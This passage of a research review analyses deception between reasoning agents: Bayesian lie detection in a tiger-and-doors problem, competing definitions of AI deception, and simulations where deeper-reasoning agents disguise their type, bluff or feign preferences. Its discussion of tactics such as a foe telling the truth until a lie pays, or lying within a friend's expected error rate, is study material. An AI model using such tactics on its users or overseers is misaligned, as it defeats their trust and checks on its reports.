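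Agent $i$ should expect a lie only if $j$ would expect to gain from lying. In Gmytrasiewicz's example, $i$ models $j$ as a level-1 agent that does expect to gain, because it takes $i$ for a literal listener, who may believe anything. The 2020 paper leaves open whether one can build "a sort of a Bayesian lie detector". Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz took up the subject in *Telling Friend from Foe* (2021), a paper for a workshop on trust in agent societies. Their later work on literal listeners describes another 2021 paper, in which they demonstrated cooperative and deceptive cases by assuming that the listener at the bottom level was gullible.

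### A worked example

The following example is original to this report. The tiger is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The speaker and the listener each hear one growl, which comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. The listener assigns probability 0.7 to the speaker being a friend, who names the side it heard, and 0.3 to the speaker being a foe, who names the opposite side. The speaker says "left".

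A friend says "left" with probability 0.85 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 if it is on the right. A foe's probabilities are reversed. Multiplying these probabilities by the priors gives the first column of numbers below. The other two columns show how those numbers change when the listener then hears a growl itself.

| Tiger | Speaker | After "left" | Then a growl from the left | Or a growl from the right |
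|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Friend | 0.595 | 0.846 | 0.222 |
| Left | Foe | 0.045 | 0.064 | 0.017 |
| Right | Friend | 0.105 | 0.026 | 0.222 |
| Right | Foe | 0.255 | 0.064 | 0.539 |
| **Belief in "left"** | | **0.64** | **0.91** | **0.24** |
| **Belief in "friend"** | | **0.70** | **0.87** | **0.44** |

The message alone leaves the probability that the speaker is a friend at 0.7, since friends and foes are equally likely to say "left". But that probability now depends on where the tiger is. It is 0.93 if the tiger is on the left and 0.29 if it is on the right. Any later evidence about the tiger's location is therefore also evidence about the speaker, so a growl from the right lowers both the probability that the tiger is on the left and the probability that the speaker is a friend.

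If the listener were certain that the speaker was a friend, the message would count for as much as a growl the listener heard itself. Because the speaker may be lying, the message counts for about a third as much, but it can still change what the listener does. With the original payoffs and one action left, the listener needs a belief of 0.9 to open a door. Hearing a growl from the left would raise its belief only to 0.85, but adding the message raises it to 0.91.

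If $h$ is the probability that the speaker is a friend and $q$ is the speaker's hearing accuracy, then

$$P(\text{left}\mid\text{"left"})=hq+(1-h)(1-q).$$

When $h$ is 0.5, the belief in "left" is 0.5 for any $q$, so the message carries no information about the tiger. The listener can still use the message to learn about the speaker. If the listener then hears a growl from the left, its belief in "friend" rises from 0.5 to 0.75. When $h$ is 0.2, the belief in "left" falls to 0.29, so the listener treats the message as evidence for the opposite side.

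Further messages from the same speaker help only a little. Suppose the tiger stays put and the speaker hears a new growl each round and reports it, either always truthfully or always in reverse. Two messages of "left" raise the listener's belief that the tiger is on the left from 0.64 to 0.69, but a long run of mostly "left" messages raises it only to 0.7. After such a run, the listener is sure that the speaker is either a friend with the tiger on the left or a foe with the tiger on the right. The listener cannot use more messages to tell these cases apart, because both produce the same pattern of messages.

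### When the foe expects to be doubted

The foe in this example always lies because it expects the listener to lean towards whatever it says. If $h$ is 0.7, that expectation is correct, and lying remains the foe's best choice even if it knows exactly how the listener reasons. If $h$ is 0.2, the expectation is wrong because the listener leans right after hearing "left", so a foe that foresees this should report what it really heard.

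A listener that expects this more sophisticated foe can treat the message as honest, since friend and foe now both report what they hear. Its belief in "left" becomes 0.85, compared with 0.29 under the simpler model. A foe that reasons one step further lies again. The same prior and message can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how many steps of reasoning the listener attributes to the foe.

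In a well-known Chinese story, the strategist Kongming lit campfires along the road where he lay in ambush. His enemy Cao Cao took the fires for a trick, chose that road and was ambushed. A listener that reverses messages also misunderstands truthful friends. A friend who says "left" sends it towards the tiger, and would have to say "right" to be understood.

An equilibrium stops the alternation by making the message uninformative. When $h$ is 0.2, the foe tells the truth three times in eight in one equilibrium. Friends and foes together then tell the truth exactly half the time, so the listener learns nothing from the message and the foe gains nothing by changing its behaviour. A finite-level listener can instead spread its probability over foes of different depths. If it thinks a foe is equally likely to lie or to have foreseen the reversal, its belief in "left" after the message is 0.57.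 This belief is cautious, but it depends on the listener's guess about the mix of foes.

### A prior without a foe

A listener that is certain the speaker is a friend can't learn otherwise. When the growls it hears contradict the speaker's messages, it concludes that one of the two agents has misheard.

Suppose such a listener treats every message as an extra growl and opens a door once one side is two ahead. Alone, it would choose the tiger's door 3 per cent of the time. If a foe beside it hears equally well and always reports the opposite of what it hears, then in each round the listener's growl and the foe's message both favour the correct side with probability 0.13, both favour the wrong side with probability 0.13, and otherwise cancel. The listener therefore opens the tiger's door half the time, while being 97 per cent sure of its choice each time.

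Assigning even a small initial probability to the speaker being a foe eventually fixes this. Suppose the tiger moves at random after every round and the listener starts with a probability of 0.01 that the speaker is a foe. Each round in which growl and message disagree roughly triples the odds that the speaker is a foe, and each agreement reduces them by the same factor. Once disagreements outnumber agreements by five, the listener thinks the speaker is more likely a foe than not. With a real foe, this takes about ten rounds on average, though the listener may have opened a door long before then.

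### A lie or an honest mistake

Suppose the listener believes with probability 0.7 that the speaker is a friend. The speaker says "left", and someone then opens the doors and shows that the tiger was on the right. The message was certainly false, but the probability that it was a lie is only 0.71. The other 0.29 is the probability that the speaker is a friend who misheard the growl.

That figure depends on how well informed the listener thinks the speaker is. If the speaker's hearing is only 60 per cent accurate, a false report is a lie with probability 0.39. A false report is therefore stronger evidence of lying when the speaker is better informed, and a listener that overestimates a friend's knowledge will tend to mistake the friend for a liar. For example, a friend with 60 per cent accurate hearing gets its first two reports wrong with probability 0.16. When both are wrong, a listener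 that checks them and assumes 85 per cent accuracy will put the probability that the speaker is a friend at only 0.07.

The modeller can reduce this problem by adding a frame for an honest speaker with poor hearing. Suppose the listener gives 0.6 to a friend who hears well, 0.1 to a friend who hears nothing useful and guesses, and 0.3 to a foe who hears well and reports the opposite. After ten checked reports, five true and five false, these probabilities become 0.16, 0.76 and 0.08. The foe is unlikely because it would have been wrong more often. Without the extra frame, the same record would leave the probability of "friend" unchanged at 0.7.

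Checking the facts can't always show whether a speaker is lying. A friend whose instrument reliably points the wrong way sends the same reports as a foe whose instrument works. To tell them apart, the listener needs evidence of what the speaker believed. The speaker's actions may provide it, as Joe's shorts did. If $j$ says that the tiger is on the left and then opens the left door, it probably didn't believe its own message.

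Bridewell and Isaac, in *Reasoning About Deceit*, argue that a listener also needs to know how a speaker is being insincere. Their example is a used-car salesman who says a car's wheels are in great condition. If he is lying, the wheels are probably bad. If he doesn't know their condition and is just talking, the buyer learns nothing about them. He may also be telling the truth to draw attention away from another fault, in which case the wheels are fine and the buyer should ask about the engine. Of these three kinds of insincerity, the friend and foe in the worked example cover only lying. A CIPOMDP could represent the other two, but the modeller would need a frame for a speaker whose words don't depend on its belief, and messages on more than one topic.

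Nobody can observe a motive directly, so Bridewell and Isaac say that the listener must infer it from the statement and whatever else it knows about the speaker. In another of their examples, Alistair tells his friend Will that he is a great singer, and the judges at a talent show then laugh at Will. Either Alistair can't tell good singing from bad or he was being polite. If he has shown good taste in music before, politeness is the better explanation. The difference affects what Will does next, because he can correct a mistaken belief by explaining but may need to challenge a lie.

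### How people design and detect lies

A 2006 review found that people detect lies with about 54 per cent accuracy, little better than chance. Much of that research looked at the speaker's manner, such as facial expressions and pauses. *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) instead studied the content of lies, using a game in which both players' payoffs were known.

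The sender draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reports how many are red. In one version, the sender earns a point for each red marble in the report and the receiver earns a point for each blue one. The receiver can accept the report or call it a lie. If the receiver catches a lie, the receiver gains 5 points and the sender loses 5. If the accusation is false, the receiver loses 5. In the first experiment, 212 students played 100 rounds each, alternating between the roles. They believed they were playing another person, but the opponent was a computer.

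The players were told to win by as many points as possible. Given the payoffs, a receiver with that aim should reject a report of seven red marbles if the probability of a lie is above 0.26, but a report of two only if that probability is above 0.56. So the receiver should sometimes reject a report that is probably true.

Senders lied more when the truth was worse for them. When red marbles earned them points, each extra red marble they drew reduced the odds of a lie by about a quarter. They also adjusted their lies to the contents of the box, which both players could see. The table gives the average false report when five of the ten marbles drawn were red.

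| Red marbles in the box | Sender earns points for red | Sender earns points for blue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.80 | 3.64 |
| 50% | 5.48 | 5.00 |
| 80% | 6.33 | 5.52 |

(The averages come from a fitted line and include accidental errors, since Oey and colleagues counted every false report as a lie.)

Receivers allowed for the sender's motive. When half the marbles in the box were red, the report that receivers were most likely to accept was 3.6 if the sender profited from red marbles and 6.6 if the sender profited from blue ones. A receiver who ignored motives would have found a report of five the most believable. Receivers also accepted higher numbers when the box contained more red marbles.

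A second experiment, with 258 students, gave the two players different information. The receiver saw only part of the box through a window, while the sender saw all of it and knew what the receiver could see. The size of the lies depended mainly on the receiver's view, which had an estimated effect size of 0.119, compared with 0.003 for the sender's own view. However, when asked what the receiver believed, senders gave answers that leaned somewhat towards what they themselves knew.

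These results fit a model in which each player reasons about how the other will respond, and count against simpler accounts in which people add a small, fixed exaggeration to the truth. Oey and colleagues have each player assign probabilities to opponents of different reasoning depths, using a Poisson distribution, so that the model doesn't alternate endlessly between believing a message and reversing it. Researchers usually fit the distribution's average depth to human behaviour, so it provides little independent evidence of how deeply people reason. The experiments show that both players take the other's goals or beliefs into account, but do not establish a maximum depth of reasoning.

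The game also leaves out the hardest part of the friend-or-foe problem, which is working out whose side the speaker is on. Every receiver knew that the sender gained from a successful exaggeration. The stakes were low and the players had no reputation to protect. Swapping roles every round may also have reminded them to consider the other player's point of view.

### Checking for oneself

Gmytrasiewicz suggests several ways for a listener to protect itself. The simplest is to check the message before acting on it, as one might look at a thermometer before getting dressed. In the worked example, opening the right door immediately after the message has an expected payoff of −29.6. That payoff rises to about 0.1 if the listener first hears one growl from the left, and to 8.1 if it hears two. The listener loses one point each time it listens for a growl.

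Checking also makes later messages more useful. Suppose the tiger moves and the same speaker says "left" again. If the first check agreed with the speaker, the listener's belief in "left" goes to 0.76, compared with 0.64 the first time. If the check disagreed, the belief goes to 0.46, so the listener slightly favours "right".

This works only if the listener has evidence that the speaker doesn't control and enough time to use it before acting. The human who had to decide whether to deploy an AI system based on the system's own report had no such evidence. If the speaker can also fake growls, the listener has to treat them as messages that may be false too.

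### Punishing lies

The threat of revenge or lost trust may keep Joe honest. Gmytrasiewicz compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate because the other can punish defection.

How far you can trust Joe depends on how much he values the future. Suppose a prank is worth 5 to him, and your trust is worth 1 to him on every later day. If his discount factor is $\gamma$, he loses $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ when he loses your trust for good. This is 9 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, so he tells the truth, but only 4 when $\gamma$ is 0.8, so he lies. It also depends on how often you would catch him. If you would detect only half his pranks, his expected loss at $\gamma=0.9$ falls to 4.5, and the prank becomes worthwhile.

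Honest mistakes make the threat harder to use. In the tiger problem, a friend that hears correctly 85 per cent of the time is wrong in 15 per cent of rounds, so a listener that cuts off any speaker after one false report will soon cut off its friends too. If the listener tolerates the error rate it expects from a friend, a foe with perfect hearing can lie in 15 per cent of rounds and have the same record as an honest speaker, while saving its lies for the rounds that matter most.

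A threat to ignore Joe after a prank must also be believable. Ignoring him means losing his good forecasts as well as his bad ones, so you may both prefer to make up, and he may count on that. If you both know which day is your last together, he has nothing to lose by pranking you that day. That can weaken the threat on the day before too, because your trust is worth less to him if you won't believe him on the last day anyway.

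Finally, the speaker has to expect the listener to learn. A level-1 speaker that models you as averaging its messages into your belief with a fixed weight expects you to be just as trusting later, so it sees no reason to limit its lies. It could foresee losing your trust if it thought you were counting how often its messages matched the facts. A listener that suspects strategic lies is at level 2, so the speaker needs to be at level 3 to foresee that you will reason about its motives. You need to be at level 4 to rely on its fear of that reasoning.

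### Thinking further ahead or at a higher level

Gmytrasiewicz says that out-thinking the other agent, by nesting beliefs more deeply or planning further ahead, is crucial to avoiding exploitation, but leaves the detailed analysis to later work.

The listener's planning horizon matters because a foe may tell the truth until a lie is worth more. Suppose the speaker reports truthfully for five rounds in which little is at stake, and the listener confirms every report. If the only foe in the listener's prior is one that always lies, the probability of "foe" falls from 0.3 to less than 0.0001, and the listener will believe almost any report in the sixth round. If the prior instead contains a foe that waits for a large enough prize, the probability stays at 0.3, because that foe would also send five true reports. To consider such a foe, the listener has to plan at least as far ahead as the foe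 does and work out which later lie would make the wait worthwhile.

Reasoning at a higher level lets the listener predict a foe that expects to be doubted, but only if the listener also judges the foe's depth of reasoning correctly. When $h = 0.2$, a listener that assumes the foe has foreseen the reversal gives "left" a probability of 0.85. If the foe is actually a simple liar, the correct probability is 0.29, so the extra reasoning makes the listener's belief less accurate. Only one of two agents can be the deeper reasoner, and Alon and colleagues argue that the shallower one cannot correctly infer the other's intentions.

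## What counts as deception, and how a deeper reasoner deceives

An agent that reasons more deeply than its opponent can win without deception, as a chess player can by looking further ahead. Researchers have proposed definitions to separate deception from ordinary skill that are exact enough to apply to simulated agents. These definitions conflict on some ordinary cases, including whether two equally deep reasoners can deceive each other.

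### Three definitions

In the 2026 version of their paper, Alon and colleagues set four conditions that a deceptive policy must meet:

1. Deceiving pays. The deceiver expects to earn at least as much from this policy as from any other.
2. For some part of the interaction, the victim thinks a false type of the deceiver at least as likely as the true one.
3. The false belief leads the victim to act to its own loss and the deceiver's benefit.
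4. The deceiver reasons more deeply than the victim, so it has a higher DoM.

The false type in the second condition can include false beliefs. For example, a foe may want you to think that it is a friend and that it believes you are a friend too.

The loss in the third condition is the difference between what the victim earns and what it would have earned by seeing through the deception. The victim can't calculate this, so Alon and colleagues estimate it as the reward the victim received minus the reward it expected under its false belief. This estimate can be far from the actual loss. If a dealer persuades you that your valuable painting is worth 500 and you sell it for 500, the estimated loss is zero because you received what you expected, even though you actually lost a lot.

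In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) start from a philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. They define belief and intention by behaviour, which avoids the question of whether a machine really has either. Their definitions use a structural causal game, a diagram of which variables affect which, including each agent's decisions and payoffs. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it known the statement was false. It intends an effect if it would have chosen differently had the effect been certain to happen anyway.

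Their main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and a target then decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. In one equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

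A weak signaller in this equilibrium gets 2 for defending, while retreating would provoke an attack and leave it with 1. If the target would not attack either way, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3. It therefore defends to prevent the attack, and so intends that effect. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies the same test to this game. The target does not attack, just as if it knew the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked had it known the signaller was weak. It therefore has a false belief whenever the signaller is weak. The signaller does not share this belief, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak.

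The last step shows a drawback of defining belief by behaviour. A strong signaller would also defend in either case, so by this test it doesn't believe that it is strong, even though it can see that it is.

The definition excludes honest mistakes, such as a tennis umpire's sincere but wrong call, and accidents, such as a true message about a minefield that noise garbles on its way to a submarine. An earlier definition, in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), is broader. It defines an incentive to deceive without mentioning beliefs or intentions. Roughly, a signaller has this incentive if it influences the target's decision only through what the target doesn't know, and the target would have acted differently if it had seen the truth. This covers an AI system that isn't trying to mislead anyone but reports a diamond's location in coordinates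 too precise for a human to understand, because it is rewarded for precision.

Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, define deception as the intention to make another agent believe something that the deceiver thinks is false, to achieve a further goal. They treat successful deception separately. In their account, the deceiver needs a model of the target's mind to work out what the target will conclude, but it doesn't have to reason more deeply than the target in general.

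In their example, a car dealer thinks a car is unsafe and knows the buyer will buy it if the buyer believes it is safe. The dealer estimates the chance that a lie will succeed by multiplying the buyer's trust, the dealer's skill at reading that trust, and the dealer's confidence in its model of the buyer. If each is 0.8, the estimate is 0.51. A "reckless" dealer lies if the estimate is at least 0.25, while a "cautious" one lies only if it is at least 0.75.

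### Hard cases

The table applies the definitions to five cases. For Ward and colleagues it uses the 2023 version.

| Case | Alon and colleagues | Ward and colleagues | Sarkadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A white lie that costs the hearer nothing | No | Only if it aims to change what the hearer does | Yes, if the speaker has a further goal |
| A true but misleading statement | Yes, if the four conditions hold | Yes | Yes |
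| A bluff between equals | No | Yes | Yes |
| An attempt that fails | No | No | Yes, as an attempt |
| Refusing offers to push a purely reactive sender | They say yes | No, if the sender only follows a fixed rule | No |

**White lies.** *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* counts white lies as lies, because the speaker says something it believes to be false and intends the hearer to believe it. They fail the third condition of Alon and colleagues if the hearer loses nothing. Praising a bad singer can later meet that condition if the singer enters a talent show because of the praise and the flatterer gains. Ward and colleagues (2022) prove that if a speaker affects a rational hearer only through the hearer's own decision, the hearer does best when the speaker is truthful. Within their model, a lie can therefore benefit the hearer only in some other way, such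 as by being pleasant to hear.

None of the definitions of deception requires a false statement. Sarkadi and colleagues point out that a deceiver can deceive by telling the truth if it believes the statement that leads to the false conclusion. The dealer could truthfully say that the car has passed every inspection, knowing that the buyer will wrongly infer that the brakes are sound. A listener that only checks whether statements are true will miss this kind of deception.

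In their simulations, an honest statement can also lead to a false belief. If the buyer's trust is only 0.4, the dealer's estimate falls to 0.26, and a cautious dealer admits that the car is unsafe. A sceptical buyer takes this for a lie and buys the car. Sarkadi and colleagues call this "unintended deception", though it doesn't fit their own definition. It happens because their sceptic believes the opposite of whatever it distrusts. A buyer who ignored the dealer would still not know whether the car was safe.

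**Bluffs between equals.** The war game meets the first three of Alon and colleagues' conditions when the signaller is weak: the signaller gains by bluffing, the target gives the false type a probability of 0.9, and the target loses 1 by not attacking. But the target needn't be a shallower reasoner. It may know exactly how signallers behave and still be unable to tell which ones are weak. The probability it assigns is also correct, since nine in ten signallers are strong.

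Alon and colleagues justify their fourth condition by saying that deception lasts only if the victim remains unaware of it. The target here is aware that it may be facing a bluff, yet the bluff works every time. They also cite poker as a standard example of deception, and equally good poker players bluff each other. Deeper reasoning is therefore better understood as one way to deceive than as part of the definition of deception.

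In ordinary English, someone who lies to you and fails to convince you has only tried to deceive you, and Alon and Ward use the word the same way. But an agent whose lie fails may later succeed with a more trusting listener, so Sarkadi and colleagues' separate category for attempted deception is more useful for deciding whom to trust.

Alon and colleagues consider a receiver who turns down small offers of money so that the sender will make larger ones. The sender has no model of the receiver. It only records which offers failed and which succeeded, and raises its offer after a refusal. They count the refusals as deceptive because refusing plants "false-beliefs" in the sender's "mind" (the quotation marks are theirs).

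This sender assigns no probabilities to types of receiver, so on a strict reading their second condition cannot apply. Their distinction between manipulation and deception suggests a better description. They define manipulation as changing another agent's behaviour for one's own benefit without detection, as when a trickster pulls a coin back out of a vending machine after getting a drink. Deception is manipulation that works through false beliefs. By these definitions, the receiver manipulates the sender without deceiving it.

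### Passing as random in the ultimatum game

The reactive sender comes from Alon and colleagues' simulations of the ultimatum game, in which the same two players play 12 rounds. In each round, the sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money, which can be any multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered. If it refuses, both get nothing.

The receiver is at DoM(0), so it assumes that the sender doesn't model anyone. It considers three types of sender. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability. The other two types are reactive senders with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, where the threshold is the smallest amount the sender wants to keep. Their first offer is usually near zero. After a refusal they offer more than the refused amount, and after an acceptance they never offer more than the accepted amount.

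Refusing a random sender's offer is pointless because the next offer doesn't depend on it, so the receiver should accept every offer. But refusing a reactive sender's offer brings a better one. Suppose the sender with the lower threshold starts by offering 0.1 and raises its offer by 0.1 after each refusal. No strategy earns the receiver more than refusing five times and then accepting 0.6 in each of the seven remaining rounds, which gives the receiver 4.2 in total and the sender 2.8.

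A DoM(1) sender simulates the receiver's reasoning, so it can predict that it will do much better if the receiver believes it is random. In the simulations, it opens with a fairly high offer and then cuts its offers sharply. The high first offer costs the sender money, but it makes the sender look random because a reactive sender would be very unlikely to open that way.

To illustrate how the receiver's belief changes, this example uses the softmax temperature of 0.1 from the simulations and assumes that the receiver starts by giving each type a probability of 1/3. A reactive sender of either kind would open with 0.5 about 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 9.1 per cent for a random sender. Suppose the sender opens with 0.5, the receiver accepts, and the sender then offers 0.1 twice, with a refusal in between.

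| Offer | Probability from a random sender | Probability from a reactive sender | Belief in "random" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, which the receiver accepts | 0.091 | 0.012 | 0.80 |
| 0.1, which the receiver refuses | 0.091 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 again | 0.091 | 0 | 1 |

Alon and colleagues explain the disguise by noting that a random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so no series of low offers is unusual for that type. This explanation is incomplete because, under Bayes' rule, the receiver's belief also depends on how likely the other types are to make the same offers. In the second row, the low offer is what a reactive sender would make, and it undoes most of the effect of the generous opening. The third offer rules out the reactive type, because a reactive sender never repeats an offer that the receiver has refused.

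Bayesian updating helps the sender here because it can only divide probability among the types in the prior, which don't include the true one, a sender pretending to be random. Each time the sender acts in a way a reactive sender would not, "random" gains probability, even if the whole series of offers would be a strange coincidence for a random sender. Once the probability of the reactive types reaches zero, further updating cannot raise it.

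From then on the receiver accepts every offer. If the sender offers 0.1 in every remaining round, the receiver ends up with 1.5 and the sender with 9.5, compared with 4.2 and 2.8 when the sender does not disguise itself.

In the simulations, the receiver gave "random" a higher probability than either reactive type in all 12 rounds. On average, a DoM(1) sender with a threshold of 0.1 kept 40 per cent more than the receiver expected, and one with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70 per cent more. The receiver never changed its behaviour in response.

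For this trick to work, the sender needs a suitable type to imitate. If the receiver's prior didn't include a random sender, the receiver would refuse low offers that followed a generous opening. Alon and colleagues expect that the sender would then look for another type to imitate, and that deception will occur whenever the victim's prior includes a type that the victim treats better than the deceiver's own.

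### Bluffing, and calling the bluff

Their second game shows what happens when the victim is the deeper reasoner. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and whatever the row player wins, the column player loses. Nature first picks one of two payoff tables with equal probability. The row player is assumed to know which one, but the column player has to work it out from the row player's choices, since neither player sees any payoffs until the end. The table entries are the row player's winnings.

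| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A row player that doesn't model its opponent mostly chooses the top row in game 1 and the bottom row in game 2, because those rows have higher average payoffs. A DoM(0) column player soon recognises the game from these choices and chooses the column where both players get 0.

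A DoM(1) row player in game 1 therefore begins with the bottom row. The column player concludes that this is game 2 and chooses "left", which would lose it nothing in game 2 but loses it 4 points in game 1. As long as the column player believes the bluff, the row player loses nothing by bluffing, because it earns 4 points from either row in that column. In the simulations, the row player finished 7 points ahead on average, out of a possible 8.

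A DoM(2) column player expects this bluff. When it sees the bottom row, it infers that the game is game 1 and chooses "right", so the row player loses 2. The DoM(1) row player cannot model an opponent that sees through the bluff, so it attributes the unexpected choices to softmax noise and keeps bluffing. Its reasoning is the same as against a DoM(0) opponent, which it does deceive.

### Feigned interest in a shop

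*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) follows the contest through more levels. A buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller watches, then prices one more apple and one more orange, and the buyer buys one of them. The buyer gains the value of each fruit it eats, minus the distance walked the first time and the price paid the second time. The seller gets the price. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances, and so do the two prices.

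The seller doesn't know how much the buyer likes each fruit. The simplest buyer, at DoM(−1), makes each choice without considering how it affects later ones. Because the fruits' values sum to 10 and so do their distances, this buyer walks to the apple if it values the apple at more than the distance to it. If the buyer walks 8 steps to the apple, a DoM(0) seller infers that the apple is worth at least 8 to the buyer and charges just under 8 for the next one.

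A DoM(1) buyer foresees this. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9 steps away, and the buyer values them at 0.5 and 9.5 respectively. To keep the arithmetic simple, also suppose the buyer always makes its best choice, although the study used softmax.

- If the buyer walks to the orange, it gains 0.5. The seller now knows how much it likes oranges and charges 9, so the second orange also gains it 0.5, for a total of 1.
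- If it walks to the apple, it loses 0.5. The seller has learned almost nothing and charges 5 for each fruit. The buyer then buys the orange and gains 4.5, for a total of 4.

The buyer feigns interest in the apple, and in this simplified version it does so no matter how much it prefers oranges. When the apple is farther away, the feigning is subtler. At 7 steps, the simple buyer starts choosing the apple once it values apples at 7, but the DoM(1) buyer in the study waits until about 7.5, because choosing the orange makes the seller underestimate how much the buyer likes apples and charge less for them.

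A DoM(2) seller knows about these tricks. When the apple is very close, it knows that every buyer would take it, so it learns nothing from the choice and ignores it. To measure how much a seller's belief changes, Alon and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its belief before and after it sees the choice:

$$D_{KL}=\int p(r\mid a)\,\log\frac{p(r\mid a)}{p(r)}\,dr$$

Here $r$ is the buyer's value for the apple and $a$ is the buyer's first choice. The divergence is zero if the belief stays the same. In the simplified version, a DoM(0) seller that sees a buyer take an apple 1 step away rules out only values below 1. Its belief changes from uniform on $[0, 10]$ to uniform on $[1, 10]$, so the divergence is $\log(10/9)$, or about 0.11.

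| Distance to the apple | Belief change of a DoM(0) seller that sees the buyer take it | Belief change of a DoM(2) seller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 1.20 | 1.61 |

The last row shows that the deeper seller gives more weight than the naive one to a choice that would be a bad way to deceive it. A buyer that wanted to hide a liking for apples would have taken the nearby orange, so one that walks 7 steps to an apple must like apples very much.

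Alon and colleagues also measure the mutual information between the buyer's values and its first choice, which is how much the choice reveals about those values on average. In the simplified version, the naive buyer's choice reveals 1 bit when the fruits are equally far away and 0.47 bits when the apple is 1 step away. The DoM(1) buyer's choice reveals nothing when the apple is 1 step away, because it always takes the apple. A sceptical seller can avoid being misled by that choice, but it can't recover the missing information. At this distance it charges 5 for each fruit, just as the naive seller does.

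A DoM(3) buyer models the sceptical seller but finds few new ways to deceive it. It mostly behaves like the DoM(1) buyer, with small changes when the fruits are at similar distances. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of deeper reasoning may level off, at least in games like this one. In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon contrasts his findings with an earlier prediction that deception would set off an arms race in depth of reasoning.

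These buyers and sellers only maximise their own payoffs, whereas the designers in some earlier work rewarded agents directly for concealing their intentions. Their ability to model each other would not have led to deception without a conflict of interest. If the seller had wanted to stock the fruit the buyer preferred, the buyer would have had a reason to make its preference clear.

### Why a shallower agent seems bound to lose

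Alon and colleagues conclude in the 2026 paper that agents with low DoM are "doomed to be manipulated" by those with higher DoM. Their argument can be set out in six steps:

1. An agent at DoM($k$) can model only agents at DoM($k-1$) or below.
2. Its prior therefore rules out an opponent at DoM($k+1$), whatever the evidence.
3. It must attribute whatever the opponent does to one of the shallower types in its prior, and so to a false type.
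4. The opponent can simulate the agent, including how it will update its beliefs and what it will do next.
5. The opponent can therefore compare all the ways it might behave and choose the one that leads the agent to respond best for the opponent. Honest behaviour is one of the options, so the opponent does at least as well as it would by being honest.
6. If their interests conflict, what the opponent gains comes at the agent's expense.

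The first two steps follow from how I-POMDPs define levels. They show that the agent can't identify its opponent's true type. This doesn't always matter, because the agent needs to predict the opponent's behaviour, and it can sometimes do that well by using a simpler type.

For example, even a DoM(0) friend-or-foe listener can include in its prior a foe that follows a simple fixed rule and always reports the opposite of what it hears. A much deeper foe may reason at length about the listener and conclude that its best plan is also to report the opposite every time. The listener then has the wrong explanation for the lies, but it still predicts them and can discount the messages correctly.

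Recognising the pattern helps only if the agent can do something about it. Suppose the receiver in the ultimatum game gives probability 0.01 to a fourth type, which offers 0.5 once and 0.1 every time after that. After the three offers in the illustration, it gives this type a probability of about 0.98. But a sender that follows a fixed script would ignore refusals too, so the receiver should still accept each 0.1. To protect itself, the receiver needs to consider a sender that fakes randomness but would raise its offers if refused. Even then, a deeper sender that knows which pattern the receiver is looking for can choose another.

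### What the deceiver has to know

The fourth step assumes the deceiver knows its victim. In the ultimatum simulations, the sender knew the receiver's level, the types in its prior and its softmax temperature. A real deceiver would have to estimate these, and a wrong estimate can reduce its reward. If the DoM(1) buyer meets a seller that always charges 5 for each fruit without watching the buyer, feigning interest in the apple lowers the buyer's total from 5 to 4. The DoM(1) row player made a worse mistake by taking a DoM(2) opponent for a DoM(0) one.

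Sarkadi and colleagues partly account for this by including the deceiver's confidence in its model of the target. With trust and skill at 0.8, the reckless dealer stops lying once that confidence falls below about 0.39. Being hard to predict, or being one of many possible kinds of victim, can therefore give an agent some protection without deeper reasoning.

The fifth step shows that the deceiver does no worse than by being honest, but not that it gains anything. The DoM(3) buyer reasons more deeply than the DoM(2) seller and can simulate it perfectly, but the seller has stopped responding to the choices the buyer could most easily fake.

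Ignoring evidence can also limit the loss of an agent that reasons much less deeply than its opponent. In the game with rows and columns, a column player that ignored the row player's choices would lose an average of 2 a round to an informed opponent, while one that believes the bluff loses 4. Deeper reasoning by the row player cannot raise the first player's average loss above 2. However, a column player that could correctly read an honest row player would lose nothing.

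An agent can lose even when it isn't the shallower reasoner. The friend-or-foe listener can represent the simple foe exactly, but it judges a friend to be more likely, so it opens the right-hand door after the message "left" and one growl from the left. If the speaker is that foe, the two growls cancel out, and opening a door is worth −45 on average.

Deeper reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In the simulations of *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents mistook an honest partner for a deceptive one and did worse as a result.

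So "doomed" overstates what the argument shows. A deeper opponent can exploit a shallower agent if it knows the agent well, their interests conflict, and the agent's responses leave the opponent something to gain. All three conditions held in the ultimatum game. Even there, the receiver had some evidence that its model was wrong, because it expected about half the money from a random sender and kept getting much less.

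## Detecting a deceiver one cannot model, and the cost of false alarms

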